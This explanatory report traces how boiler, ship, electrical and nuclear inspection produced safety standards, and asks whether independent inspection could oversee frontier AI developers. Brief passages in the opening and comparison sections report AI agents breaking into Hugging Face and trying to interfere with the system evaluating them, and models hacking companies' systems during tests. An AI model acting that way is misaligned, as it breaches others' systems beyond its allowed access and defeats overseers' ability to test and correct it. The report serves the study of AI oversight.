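# Independent inspection and standards for AI developers' safety practices

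## What is an independent inspection body?

An independent inspection body is an organisation that examines dangerous equipment, or the way people run it, and judges whether it is safe. It belongs neither to the firm that runs the equipment nor to the state. Such bodies inspect boilers, ships and electrical goods in many industrial countries. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, advertises over 140 years of experience in its *Services for Steam Boilers*. In some industries, when inspectors and a firm found a remedy for a fault, the remedy went into a written standard, and inspectors then held other firms to it.

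It is an open question whether that arrangement could work for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Much of the confusion about it comes from people using "audit", "evaluation", "inspection" and "certification" interchangeably.

### Who may do what

The standard definitions come from two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines **inspection** as examining a thing and determining whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, on the basis of professional judgement, to general ones. The allowance for judgement matters here because it lets an inspector decide whether a machine meets a general requirement, such as "safe to operate", even if no rulebook describes that machine. Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, describes inspection similarly and adds that the result is true only of the moment of inspection. ISO/IEC's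 *Conformity assessment* (2026), the current standard for inspection bodies, also covers processes and work procedures, from design to operation.

An **audit** is narrower. The auditor measures something against requirements set beforehand, so an audit is impossible where nobody has written any. **Certification** is an outside party's statement that a product, process or organisation has met stated requirements. **Accreditation** is a higher body's statement that an inspector or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. A **standard** is a document that experts agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves for repeated use. Consensus, as ISO's *Consumers and Standards* explains, means that no important interest maintains its opposition on a point of substance, which is less than unanimity. **Evaluation** is the AI field's own term, usually for a test of what a model can do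 or how it behaves, though *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to the organisation that runs the model.

Countries and industries divide the work differently, but the usual powers are these:

| | Enter | Test | Advise | Publish | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Yes, by law | Sometimes | Varies | Rules, often findings | Yes: fines, loss of a licence |
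| Inspection body | By contract, or where a law requires its visit | Yes | Often, though the most independent kind may not help design what it inspects | Usually reports to the client | No, but it can withhold approval |
| Auditor | By contract or law | Checks evidence against set criteria | Little | As the terms allow | No |
| Certifier | By contract | Yes, or relies on others' tests | As a rule, no | The certificate | Can suspend or withdraw the certificate |
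| Accreditor | Visits inspectors and certifiers | Tests their competence | As a rule, no | A list of the bodies it recognises | Can suspend or withdraw recognition |
| Standards committee | No | No | Only through its text | The standard | No |

Only the regulator can punish a company directly. According to the Norwegian government's *The HSE regime in the Norwegian petroleum industry*, Norwegian oil firms need state licences, consents and approvals for all their key activities, and an agency that can refuse these can stop the work. An inspection body can only withhold its approval, and how much this harms the company depends on whether a law, an insurer or a customer requires that approval. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, kept the two roles separate in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. The Decoder reported that he wanted qualified outside parties to test AI models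 and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw them.

ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and distinguish it from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. An inspector whom nobody controls may still lack impartiality because they want the client's business next year. By these definitions, an outside consultant who works under a company's control counts as part of the company, so the consultant's work is a "first-party" activity, like a check by the company's own staff.

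### Five steps and a safety valve

The arrangement that might carry over to AI is a cycle:

1. An inspector examines an installation.
2. The inspector finds a weakness.
3. The inspector and the operator (the firm that runs the installation) work out a remedy and try it.
4. If the remedy holds up, a committee generalises it into a standard.
5. Inspectors check other operators against the standard.

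In a hypothetical case, an inspector visits a laundry to check the safety valve on its steam boiler. The valve is a spring-loaded plug that should lift when the pressure passes a set limit, releasing steam before the boiler's shell bursts. The inspector has the engineer raise the pressure under controlled conditions, but the valve stays shut past its limit. They stop the test, take the valve apart, and find that scale from hard water has cemented the plug to its seat. The manufacturer made a good valve, and the laundry followed the instructions to test it once a year, but the town's water made more frequent tests necessary.

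The inspector sits down with the engineer rather than just condemning the boiler, and learns that every test means a day's shutdown, so nobody will do one monthly whatever the rule says. They fit a hand lever that lifts the valve while the boiler is under steam, and agree that it will be pulled weekly and each pull logged. Six months later the valve opens at the right pressure. Her colleagues have found the same crust in a dozen other boilers, so they take the remedy to a standards committee. Valve makers, operators and insurers argue there about whether every boiler needs a lever or only those on hard water, and the committee eventually writes down an answer. An inspector at a brewery on the other side of the country, who has never heard of the laundry, then asks for the logbook and pulls the lever. If she finds that weekly lifting has worn the seat and the valve leaks, the work starts again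 on this new weakness.

At the laundry the inspector had to use her judgement, because the only requirement was that the boiler be safe. At the brewery she checks a detailed requirement, which an auditor could do just as well. Expert judgement is scarce, so most of the cycle's value seems to come from turning a single expert judgement into a check that less expert people can repeat thousands of times. But if the committee generalises too early, or from an unusual laundry, it will require the wrong lever on every boiler in the country.

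Real boiler standards also give the inspector a role. *Water-tube boilers and auxiliary installations*, a European project that the German standards institute DIN is following, concerns how to involve an inspection body independent of the manufacturer.

### Why not write the law first?

The more familiar approach reverses this order. A legislature decides what firms must do, an agency fills in the detail, and enforcers penalise firms that fall short. This works when somebody already knows what safe practice looks like. The regulator's main problem is then that firms know more than it does about their own risks and costs, and have reasons not to share this. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015) argues that this approach fails in industries that innovate quickly, because neither the regulator nor the firm knows what needs to be done.

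They describe a two-part answer. Firms must search their own practices for hazards and present plans for controlling them, including tests of whether the controls work. Since any such plan will miss something, firms must also report failures that could have led to a catastrophe, trace the cause, warn others in the same position, and update the design requirements for the next generation of equipment. Nuclear power in the United States works partly this way. Plants report potentially dangerous events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which alerts every other operator. This closely resembles the boiler cycle, except that a state agency oversees it.

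Their main case is Norwegian offshore oil. Norway's safety regulator warns firms about risks but refuses to propose or endorse solutions, because it fears that firms would rely on an approved solution and stop looking for a better one. That is a serious objection to having inspectors help design remedies, and to fixing those remedies in standards. But Norway's record also includes evidence against leaving solutions entirely to firms. In May 2010 gas rose to a platform in the Gullfaks field while a crew was cementing a well, and Sabel and colleagues credit a favourable wind with preventing a catastrophe. The communication failures behind it closely resembled those behind another near miss, at the Snorre A platform in 2004. On their account, the regulator had demanded improvements between the two incidents without helping firms build the capacity to make them, and the flawed reforms that followed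 added new risks. Sabel and colleagues favour more collaborative regulation, and two near misses can't settle whether they are right. Still, the episode suggests that an industry can go six years without learning from a near miss, even under a highly regarded regulator.

Inspection is an attractive starting point for AI because it doesn't need a finished rulebook. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published before February 2025, called the science of evaluation "too nascent" for outside testers to certify that a system is safe. An inspector can still work if she is candid about how much of her finding is judgement.

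Speed is a problem, though. In around 2013, ISO said an international standard took about three years on average to write, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The laundry's boiler would still be the same after three years, but an AI model would probably have had several successors.

Starting with inspection leaves room for law. A standard is voluntary until a law refers to it, and if the law refers to "the latest edition", the legal duty changes whenever the committee revises the standard. Sabel and colleagues note the political objection that all such cooperation with industry hands the state's authority to private firms.

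### What a frontier developer does

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Brundage and colleagues include systems no more than a year behind the best. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models or substantially extends what they can do. A firm that only builds another company's model into its product is not a frontier developer.

During training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Further rounds reward the model for completing tasks the way its developer wants. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so the developer has to find out afterwards how the model behaves.

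An inspection body tests models to find out what they can do. The AI Security Institute described the main methods: sets of questions that software grades automatically, probing by human experts, and studies that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only the usual tools, such as internet search. It also tests models as agents by giving them software tools and letting them carry out many steps on their own, for example to find a hidden "flag" in a target computer. The quickest tests take a few days and the deepest take several weeks. Even then, the institute said it was a long way from being able to claim it had found the most a determined person could get out of a model.

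Developers also use their models in-house, sometimes long before releasing them and sometimes without ever releasing them. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. A model with a dangerous flaw can therefore do harm before any customer uses it. Yet *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that outside testers have mostly worked through external interfaces in the period before release. After release, when customers can use the model through an app or a programming interface, developers keep updating it and attaching new tools to it.

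A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy on the risks of its AI models. In it, the company names the dangers it tests for, sets capability thresholds (such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon), and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in these terms. The same company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results, and it can amend the policy.

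An audit can establish whether the company kept its promise, using the criteria in the framework. An inspector assessing whether the promise was good enough to begin with has to rely on her own judgement, because the framework offers no criteria for that.

Parts of the cycle already exist. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them. There is not yet a developed way to turn such fixes into requirements for other developers. Assessors also lack agreed methods. In November 2026, OpenAI said that there were no standards for outsiders evaluating a company from within, as quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

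By then the subject had become urgent. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Outlook India reported that the agents had also tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Some of Anthropic's Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress and proposed that every frontier company admit permanent outside evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do so. Within a week more than 100 people had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that set out what would make such evaluators credible and linked to statements by five company heads. In November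 California sued OpenAI. The attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

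## How did boiler, ship and electrical inspection produce standards?

Boilers, ships and electrical goods were dangerous and kept failing, so people paid inspectors to look at them. The standards came later, sometimes decades later. In the autumn of 1868, for example, an engineer named Carl Isambert found wedged safety valves on boilers in south-west Germany, long before German inspectors had a common written rule for judging a boiler.

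### German owners hire an inspector

On 28 January 1865 a steam boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. The shell had cracked and the water had run low. According to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history, finding the crack early could have prevented the accident. But Mannheim lay in the Grand Duchy of Baden, which had no boiler inspections. Prussia had required official approval for boilers since 1831, and its officials had inspected them regularly since 1856.

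A year after the explosion, 22 Baden businessmen founded a company to inspect and insure boilers, the first of the associations that became the TÜV. They followed an English model, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*. The Manchester Steam Users' Association, which the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* dates to 1854, employed engineers to inspect the boilers of cotton manufacturers and other subscribers. In both countries boiler owners paid for the inspections, so inspectors worked for the people whose boilers they judged.

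This was industry self-policing with government encouragement. Few owners joined until 1868, when Baden's trade ministry called on all of them to join. Only then could the company employ its first engineer, Isambert. Besides the wedged valves, he found design faults, and owners and staff who didn't know how to run a boiler safely, so he taught as well as inspected. A year later he told the company's general meeting that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding.

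That was his own assessment, and he gave it to his employers. Meile der Innovationen also says that explosions fell quickly, but gives no count, and DW's *150 years of keeping Germans safe* says explosions continued to level factories, including one at Eschweiler in 1881. Even so, other owners were impressed enough to copy the idea. Hamburg's boiler operators and shipping companies founded the second association in June 1869, according to TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine*, and Germany had twenty associations within ten years of the Mannheim founding.

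At first the insurance company could presumably withhold little except insurance and its approval. Around 1900 the German states began handing their inspection duties to the associations. This saved the states money, let companies keep officials out of their factories, and gave the engineers' judgement legal force.

Throughout the early years, each expert decided for himself what counted as a sound boiler. Binding principles for testing boiler materials came only in the summer of 1881, and guidelines for calculating the strength of boiler shells followed three years later. Isambert had been publishing his findings, which probably helped because engineers elsewhere could compare them with their own.

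The calculation shows why boilers suited written rules so well. Steam pressure tries to split a cylindrical shell along its length, and the shell bursts at roughly this pressure:

burst pressure = (strength of the steel × plate thickness × joint efficiency) ÷ radius

Joint efficiency is the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. A boiler six feet across with plates three-eighths of an inch thick should burst at about 400 pounds per square inch, assuming steel that fails at 55,000 pounds per square inch and a seam 70% as strong as the plate, both typical for the period. With a safety factor of five, the owner may run it at up to 80 pounds per square inch. Anyone who can measure a plate and look up two numbers can repeat the check.

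### An insurer does the inspecting

In the United States, boiler inspectors worked for insurers. HSB, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, dates its founding to 30 June 1866 and had no American competitors for its first seventeen years. According to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper from the trade's fiftieth year in America, a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40 a year in the early days. By that fiftieth year, insurers spent about half of all premium income on inspection.

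An insurer had good reason to spend so much on inspection, because it had to pay when an inspector missed something. Fitch warned that any real saving on inspection risked a proportionally larger rise in losses. Customers wanted the inspections too, since a manufacturer would much rather avoid an explosion than collect insurance on one. Few ways of paying an inspector give his employer such a direct financial stake in whether he is right. In 1869, when Hartford had 2,500 boilers on its books, one in Providence suffered slight damage. The company sent an inspector at once and paid for the repair, as it reported in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*.

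In the ten years to 1915, the inspectors recorded nearly 1.69 million defects and judged a little over 10% of them dangerous. In 1915 alone they found 42,673 cases of scale stuck to the metal, 1,489 overloaded safety valves, and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge, all 40 of which they classed as dangerous. These are the company's own figures for a service it sold, but they show how an insurer that inspected thousands of boilers could learn which faults were common in a way that no single owner could.

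Hartford turned that experience into written specifications, the "Hartford Standards", in 1888. A year later the boiler makers' trade association adopted them under another name, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. But Hartford could only refuse to insure a boiler, and many owners went without insurance. Railway locomotives were mostly uninsured and exploded often. Fitch credited a recent fall in those explosions to a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had made the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers subject to its approval.

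### The crack no inspector could see

Hartford had insured and inspected Boiler No. 2 at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, since it was built in 1891. On 28 December 1904 an inspector examined the inside of the boiler and pronounced it perfectly safe. It exploded on 20 March 1905, a day after the engineer fired it up again. The blast brought down a wing of the factory with about 200 people inside. The explosion and the fire that spread through the wreckage killed 58 people and injured 117 others.

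*The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in Hartford's own magazine, The Locomotive, gave this account and blamed a "lap-joint crack". In a lap joint, the edge of one plate overlaps the edge of the next, and rivets hold the two together. A crack that starts on the inner face lies between the plates, where an inspector cannot see it, according to the New England Historical Society. The joint efficiency in the formula drops, but the inspector still records 70%. If a boiler rated at 80 pounds bursts at 80 pounds, its seam has lost four-fifths of its strength.

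Although the company that had just passed the boiler at inspection had a strong interest in calling the crack undetectable, two state inspectors and three insurance inspectors testified at the inquest that no known test could find one. The district attorney concluded that nobody was criminally responsible and that whoever had devised that type of boiler was morally responsible.

An inspector could find the fault at the laundry, but more inspections would not have helped at Brockton, where the boiler's design hid the crack. Preventing hidden cracks required a different design, the butt joint, in which the plates meet edge to edge under riveted cover strips.

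People who run old boilers still dispute whether the lap joint was to blame. When a railway preservation forum reprinted The Locomotive's article in 2010, one contributor replied that the real cause was punching the rivet holes, which hardened the metal around them. He said British inspectors had identified punching as the danger by the 1870s, and British makers went on building lap-jointed boilers safely. He is a hobbyist arguing for a design he likes, so this is weak evidence. If he is right, the Americans blamed the wrong thing but still got a workable rule, since by his account makers of butt-jointed boilers didn't leave holes that were only punched. An inspector can also see the type of joint on a finished boiler but may have no record of how the maker cut the holes.

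### Twenty-two stamps on one boiler

A second boiler exploded in Lynn, Massachusetts, in December 1906. *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906* (2012), another forum post, says the explosion ended any remaining confidence in lap joints and notes that the governor raised boiler safety in his address the following month. In 1907 the state Senate had a bill before it, *An Act To Provide For Better Protection Of Stationary Boilers Against Explosion*. A five-man state Board of Boiler Rules published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*.

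Other states wrote their own rules, and they didn't match. One official of the period recalled a boiler that carried twenty-two stamps, one for each standard it had to meet. A manufacturer selling across state lines therefore had a commercial reason to want a single code, even a strict one. Edward Meier, a boiler maker, proposed one in 1911, when he was president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). John Stevens, who chaired the committee, had sat on the Massachusetts board. Brennan lists the other members as an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer, two boiler manufacturers and a mechanical engineer.

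Many people objected to ASME's boiler code. Some manufacturers opposed limits on steam pressure, and railway managers wanted separate inspection rules for their locomotives. John Parker, a Philadelphia engineer, accused ASME of underhand attempts to sabotage his company, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. The first code is dated 1914, but ASME issued it in the spring of 1915, according to its *Standards and Certification Chronology*. By June the committee needed a procedure for answering questions about what its rules meant. In October 1916 it added a conference committee made up only of representatives of the states and cities that had adopted the code or were about to.

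The code had no force until a state enacted it, and even then each state examined inspectors in its own way. On 2 December 1919, C. O. Myers and six other chief inspectors met to set a single examination for all states, according to the National Board's *Our First 100 Years*. Their organization, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, had the slogan "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". It issued its first commission, a personal licence to inspect, in 1921. By 1924 it had commissioned 338 inspectors and put its mark on 20,000 boilers. Filing fees ranged from 25 cents for the smallest boiler to three dollars for the largest.

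Most US states and Canadian provinces eventually wrote the code into law. Massachusetts shows how the pieces fit today:

- **Who writes the rules.** Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Duties of board of boiler rules*, the state board may write its own or adopt those of a recognised engineering organisation.
- **Who inspects.** A draft of the state's regulations, the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR*, defines an authorised inspector as an employee of an insurance company who also holds a National Board commission.
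- **What the inspector can withhold.** Massachusetts General Court's *Pressure; safety appliances* forbids anyone to run a boiler above the pressure stated in its inspection certificate.

So a private society writes the rule, the state makes it legally binding, an insurer pays the inspector, and a board of public officials decides whether the inspector is competent. This arrangement took more than fifty years to develop after Hartford's founding.

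### Explosions before and after

Hartford counted 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (March 1881). *Steam*, a manual of the period, gives 198 explosions for 1887 and a ten-year average similar to the totals for those two years. ASME puts the total for the 1880s above 2,000, when the number of boilers was growing towards 100,000. On average, then, at least one boiler in 500 exploded each year.

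More than a century later, the National Board counted 127 deaths in ten years, just under 13 a year, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* (2002). The population had grown more than fivefold, so the risk per person had fallen roughly a hundredfold. The two counts come from different organisations using different methods, but no plausible error in either could explain such a large difference.

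The gap doesn't show how much inspection or the code contributed, because other things changed too. Steel replaced wrought iron in boiler drums. In the 1930s makers began to weld drums and X-ray the welds, and reliable automatic flame controls arrived. Electric motors and internal combustion engines took over much of the work that factory boilers had done. Fitch also credited laws that made employers pay for injuries. Typical working pressure, however, rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, which would have increased the danger. The national count of explosions was no lower in 1887 than in 1880, after two decades of Hartford's inspections, although Hartford covered only some boilers and the number in use grew rapidly each year.

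### Ships

Marine insurers in eighteenth-century London had to price voyages by ships they had never seen. In 1760 customers of Edward Lloyd's coffee house, where underwriters did business, formed the first **classification society** to publish a register that graded ships by the condition of their hulls and equipment. Classification societies now write rules for building ships, survey each ship during construction and at intervals afterwards, and give a "class" to those that pass. The shipowner pays the fee. Insurers commonly require class for cover, and ports and governments also rely on it, so withdrawing class can make it very hard for a ship to trade.

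Underwriters at first paid for the ship register and controlled it. Shipowners came to think its grading was unfair, particularly the weight it gave to where and when a ship was built, and they launched a rival in 1799. The two registers competed until both were in financial trouble. In 1834 they merged as Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping, which had merchants, shipowners and underwriters on its committee and published rules for surveying and classing ships. Ships had been graded for seventy years by then, but common rules seem to have needed the consent of the owners.

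Government inspection of steamboats in the United States evidently did not guarantee their safety. From 1838, federal judges appointed hull and boiler inspectors in each port, and when accidents continued, Congress strengthened the law in 1852 and put nine supervising inspectors over the local ones, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*. In April 1865, three boilers exploded on the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamship, and more than 1,500 people died.

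During the Second World War, American yards welded cargo ships together instead of riveting them. Cracks appeared in hundreds of hulls, and in January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady* broke almost in two while docked in calm water. Investigators traced the fractures to steel that turned brittle in the cold and to sharp corners that concentrated stress. Welding made matters worse because a crack could run from one plate into the next, whereas a riveted seam might have stopped it. By the end of the decade, classification societies were responding to these failures with tighter requirements for hull steel.

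### Electrical goods

Underwriters Laboratories grew out of the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, where a huge display of electric lighting alarmed the companies insuring the buildings against fire. William Merrill, a young electrical inspector, came to examine the wiring. The next year he opened a small testing laboratory with money from fire insurers. Manufacturers sent in samples, his staff tried to make them fail, and insurers learned which products they could accept.

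A wider group of insurers, engineers and electrical firms wrote the rules for wiring buildings, replacing several competing codes with the first National Electrical Code in 1897. The laboratory published its own first standard, for fire doors, in 1903.

Isambert had to visit every boiler, since each had its own water, stoker and history of neglect. Merrill's laboratory could test one lamp socket and apply the result to a million others, provided the factory kept making the same socket, so it began sending inspectors into factories to check. It could withhold its label, which mattered because insurers and city inspectors looked for it. Over time manufacturers' fees replaced the insurers' subsidy. The fees paid for a great deal of testing, but the laboratory's customers were now the firms it judged, an arrangement that has since failed badly at some certifiers.

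### What the trades shared, and what AI lacks

The time from the first findings to a written rule varied a good deal:

| What came to light | Written rule | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Defects on Isambert's first rounds, 1868 | German principles for testing materials, 1881 | 13 |
| Defects in boilers Hartford insured, from 1866 | Hartford Standards, 1888 | 22 |
| The explosion at Brockton, 1905 | Massachusetts rules, 1908 | 3 |
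| The explosion at Brockton, 1905 | ASME code, issued 1915 | 10 |
| Cracked welded hulls, 1943 | Tighter rules for hull steel, late 1940s | About 5 |
| Product tests for fire insurers, from 1894 | Underwriters Laboratories' first standard, 1903 | 9 |

Standards came quickly when a failure was impossible to ignore and someone could impose a remedy. Routine findings took much longer to become rules.

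All three trades had visible failures, such as the disaster at Brockton, which nobody could hide. AI now has some too, most obviously the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. But much of what goes wrong happens inside a developer, and outsiders hear of it only if the developer tells them or a victim notices. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) takes the TÜV as its model and calls for trusted assessors to be in place before the first disaster. That is sensible, but the boiler trade offers little precedent for it. The Mannheim owners acted unusually early, after a single death, and even they needed the ministry's help to find members.

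The trades also dealt with **measurable physical causes** of failure, which is where AI is furthest behind. An engineer can measure a plate and calculate the pressure that will burst it. Nobody can yet calculate from a model's weights what conditions will make it do something dangerous. Testers can observe bad behaviour and often reproduce it, but a model that passes may still be dangerous, as the Brockton boiler was when it passed inspection in December 1904. Unlike a boiler, a model may also try to interfere with its own test, as the Hugging Face agents reportedly did.

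An insurer, a port, or a state that required a certificate **could also refuse** whatever hadn't passed inspection. AI mostly lacks anyone with this power. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to offer cheaper cover to developers that submit to outside assessment, but they concede that AI's potential harms are global and systemic, and so harder to insure than a car accident. They also propose that developers pay a small share of their capital spending, perhaps 0.05%, into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. This would stop developers from picking lenient assessors. But an assessor paid by the fund would lose nothing directly by missing a flaw, so it wouldn't have Hartford's incentive to find one.

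Finally, inspectors saw **many similar units**, which is how Hartford knew that scale was common and missing gauges were rare. AI only partly meets this condition. All copies of a model start out identical, so testing one gives evidence about all of them, as with Merrill's lamp sockets, until the developer updates the model or attaches new tools to it. But there are only a few frontier developers, and a flaw in one company's model may not exist in another's. Their working practices are probably more alike than their models. Every frontier developer has to decide who may run an untested model, what network access to give it during a test, and whom to call if it gets out, so a weakness that an inspector finds in these practices is more likely than a model flaw to turn up again at the next company.

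## How does the nuclear industry inspect its own plants?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit company in Atlanta, inspects how American nuclear plants train control-room crews, schedule repairs and decide whether a strange reading justifies a shutdown. Every plant has to do these things, whatever its age, design or owner. INPO also helps plants fix the problems it finds, and it turns some of the fixes into standards for every other plant. It does nearly all of this alone, whereas boiler inspection needed insurers, an engineering society and state legislatures to get that far. That probably makes INPO the closest existing model for an AI inspection body.

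The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the lesson never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. Plants already had to obey the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. A presidential commission decided that the industry should also "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors.

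The owners had a selfish reason to agree, since one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, calls what followed "communitarian" regulation, meaning roughly that companies in the same trade hold one another to common rules, and he considers it a surprising success. The owners' fear was realistic. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, recalls that the 2011 Fukushima accident halted an expected nuclear revival in the United States and spurred Germany to give up nuclear power, although a Japanese company ran the plant.

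Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, INPO has 22 members, whose dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million. Its board consists of the members' chief executives and INPO's own head. INPO is therefore independent of any one plant but not of the industry. A council of outsiders advises the board.

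### An evaluation from start to finish

INPO visits each plant about every two years. In 2007 a full team had 15 to 20 people, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The largest visits now involve 18 to 25 people and also serve as reviews for the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members include every company with an operating commercial nuclear plant. WANO began its reviews in 1991, drawing on INPO's experience, according to Bewas' *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre. Between these large reviews, INPO makes a smaller visit with a core team of four, adding more people if the plant's record is worrying.

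INPO borrows many of its evaluators from other plants. They include senior reactor operators, and an executive from another company usually joins as an adviser. INPO expected the industry to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Others are on loan for 18 to 24 months and make up about a third of its technical staff. Evaluators who recently ran a control room are probably hard to fool, and they take home whatever the other plant does better. But they may be lenient with a plant because they know it could soon send someone to evaluate theirs.

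Before the team arrives, INPO's analysts study the operating data that every plant submits each month, and some evaluators come early to watch a busy period, such as a shutdown for refuelling. On site, the team spends much of its time watching people work. Evaluators put operating crews through simulated emergencies, and watch start-ups and fire drills if the plant has any planned. They cover more than a dozen areas, from water chemistry to the behaviour of senior managers.

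INPO's evaluators judge all this against its written "performance objectives", some of which are so broad that only an experienced person could apply them. One objective in 1985 was simply that operators' work should keep the plant safe and reliable. The evaluators therefore rely more on judgement, as the inspector at the laundry did, than on a checklist.

Each evaluator writes field notes recording the objective, what he saw, a finding and a recommendation. Some notes from December 1985 survive from the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because John Austin (1988), president of the company that ran it, later sent them to the NRC. In one finding, the evaluators reported that operators had recurring trouble with housekeeping, leaks into the radioactive-waste system and the control of "operator aids", the informal notes and labels that crews rely on at the controls. They recommended that managers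 set high standards, explain them to the workers and hold everyone to them. GAO observed that INPO doesn't prescribe how a plant should do such things.

Visits vary in length. USA Communications' *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes a trial of a revised procedure at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota. The whole inspection team spent a week on site and a second week writing in Atlanta, and then a smaller group returned to the plant for a third week to check the findings.

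The company's chief executive hears the results in person at an exit meeting. Four days before Peach Bottom's meeting in January 1986, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the chief executive extracts from the field notes and draft findings, with the most troubling passages marked in the margin. Evaluators also share impressions at the exit meeting that are too subjective for the written report. This seems sensible, since an experienced evaluator may sense trouble well before he can prove it.

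The chief executive also learns the plant's rating, from 1 to 5. INPO began rating plants after its annual workshop for chief executives in 1983, because the executives wanted to know more exactly how their plants compared. A 1 means excellent, and a 5 means the plant's margin of safety has shrunk substantially. According to INPO, managers at plants rated 1 or 2 criticise themselves and don't tolerate complacency, while plants rated 3 or 4 may have weak day-to-day operations, broad equipment problems and staff who lack basic knowledge.

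The company then commits in writing to specific corrections, and the next team checks whether they worked. Since 2014 INPO has also monitored plants between visits. One staff member watches data from about six plants for early signs of decline, and each American plant gets a summary twice a quarter. A plant that seems unable to recover on its own has to accept a recovery plan, with help from INPO and other companies.

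### How one plant's trouble becomes everyone's rule

Members must also report mishaps and equipment failures to an INPO database. They have six working days to file a first record of the most urgent events and 90 days for ordinary ones. INPO's analysts consider whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. If it could, INPO may send every member an event report at one of four levels:

| Level | What INPO sends | What members must do |
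|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendations after significant events, or on a critical issue or bad trend | Comply |
| 2 | Recommendations on an area of concern that affects many plants | Comply |
| 3 | News of an important event and its lessons | Review it and act as appropriate |
| 4 | Analysis of a notable trend | Review it and act as appropriate |

Evaluators check on their visits what each plant did about the level 1 and level 2 recommendations, which count as new industry standards.

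The industry's response to fuel failures shows how plant visits can lead to a new standard. Reactor fuel sits in sealed metal rods, and loose debris in the cooling water can wear holes in them. In 2017 and 2018, teams of one INPO fuel specialist and two people from other plants visited sites where rods had recently failed. They recorded the causes, the remedies each plant was trying and any practices worth copying. INPO sent the results to the whole industry in mid-2018, and in 2019 it issued a level 2 report with a new standard for preventing failures caused by debris.

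That is the same cycle as with boilers, but it took about two years, whereas ASME took ten to issue its boiler code after the Brockton explosion. INPO asks its members for help with its standards, but it doesn't have to get manufacturers, insurers and state officials to agree first, and its members have already agreed to comply. Even two years would be slow for AI, though.

A plant can also fail to learn from a warning. On 18 March 1986 operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the control rods, which govern the speed of the nuclear reaction. Other plants had already had similar mishaps. The next month Pate went to Philadelphia to complain to the company's two top executives that the company hadn't trained its operators on those earlier mishaps.

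### What makes a plant comply

INPO has no legal authority over its members, so it relies mainly on embarrassment. If a company resists, INPO's head raises the matter with its chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. The company may also have to explain itself to INPO's board, in front of the heads of other nuclear companies. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. By 2007 it had never done this, perhaps because the threat was enough or because it was reluctant to go so far.

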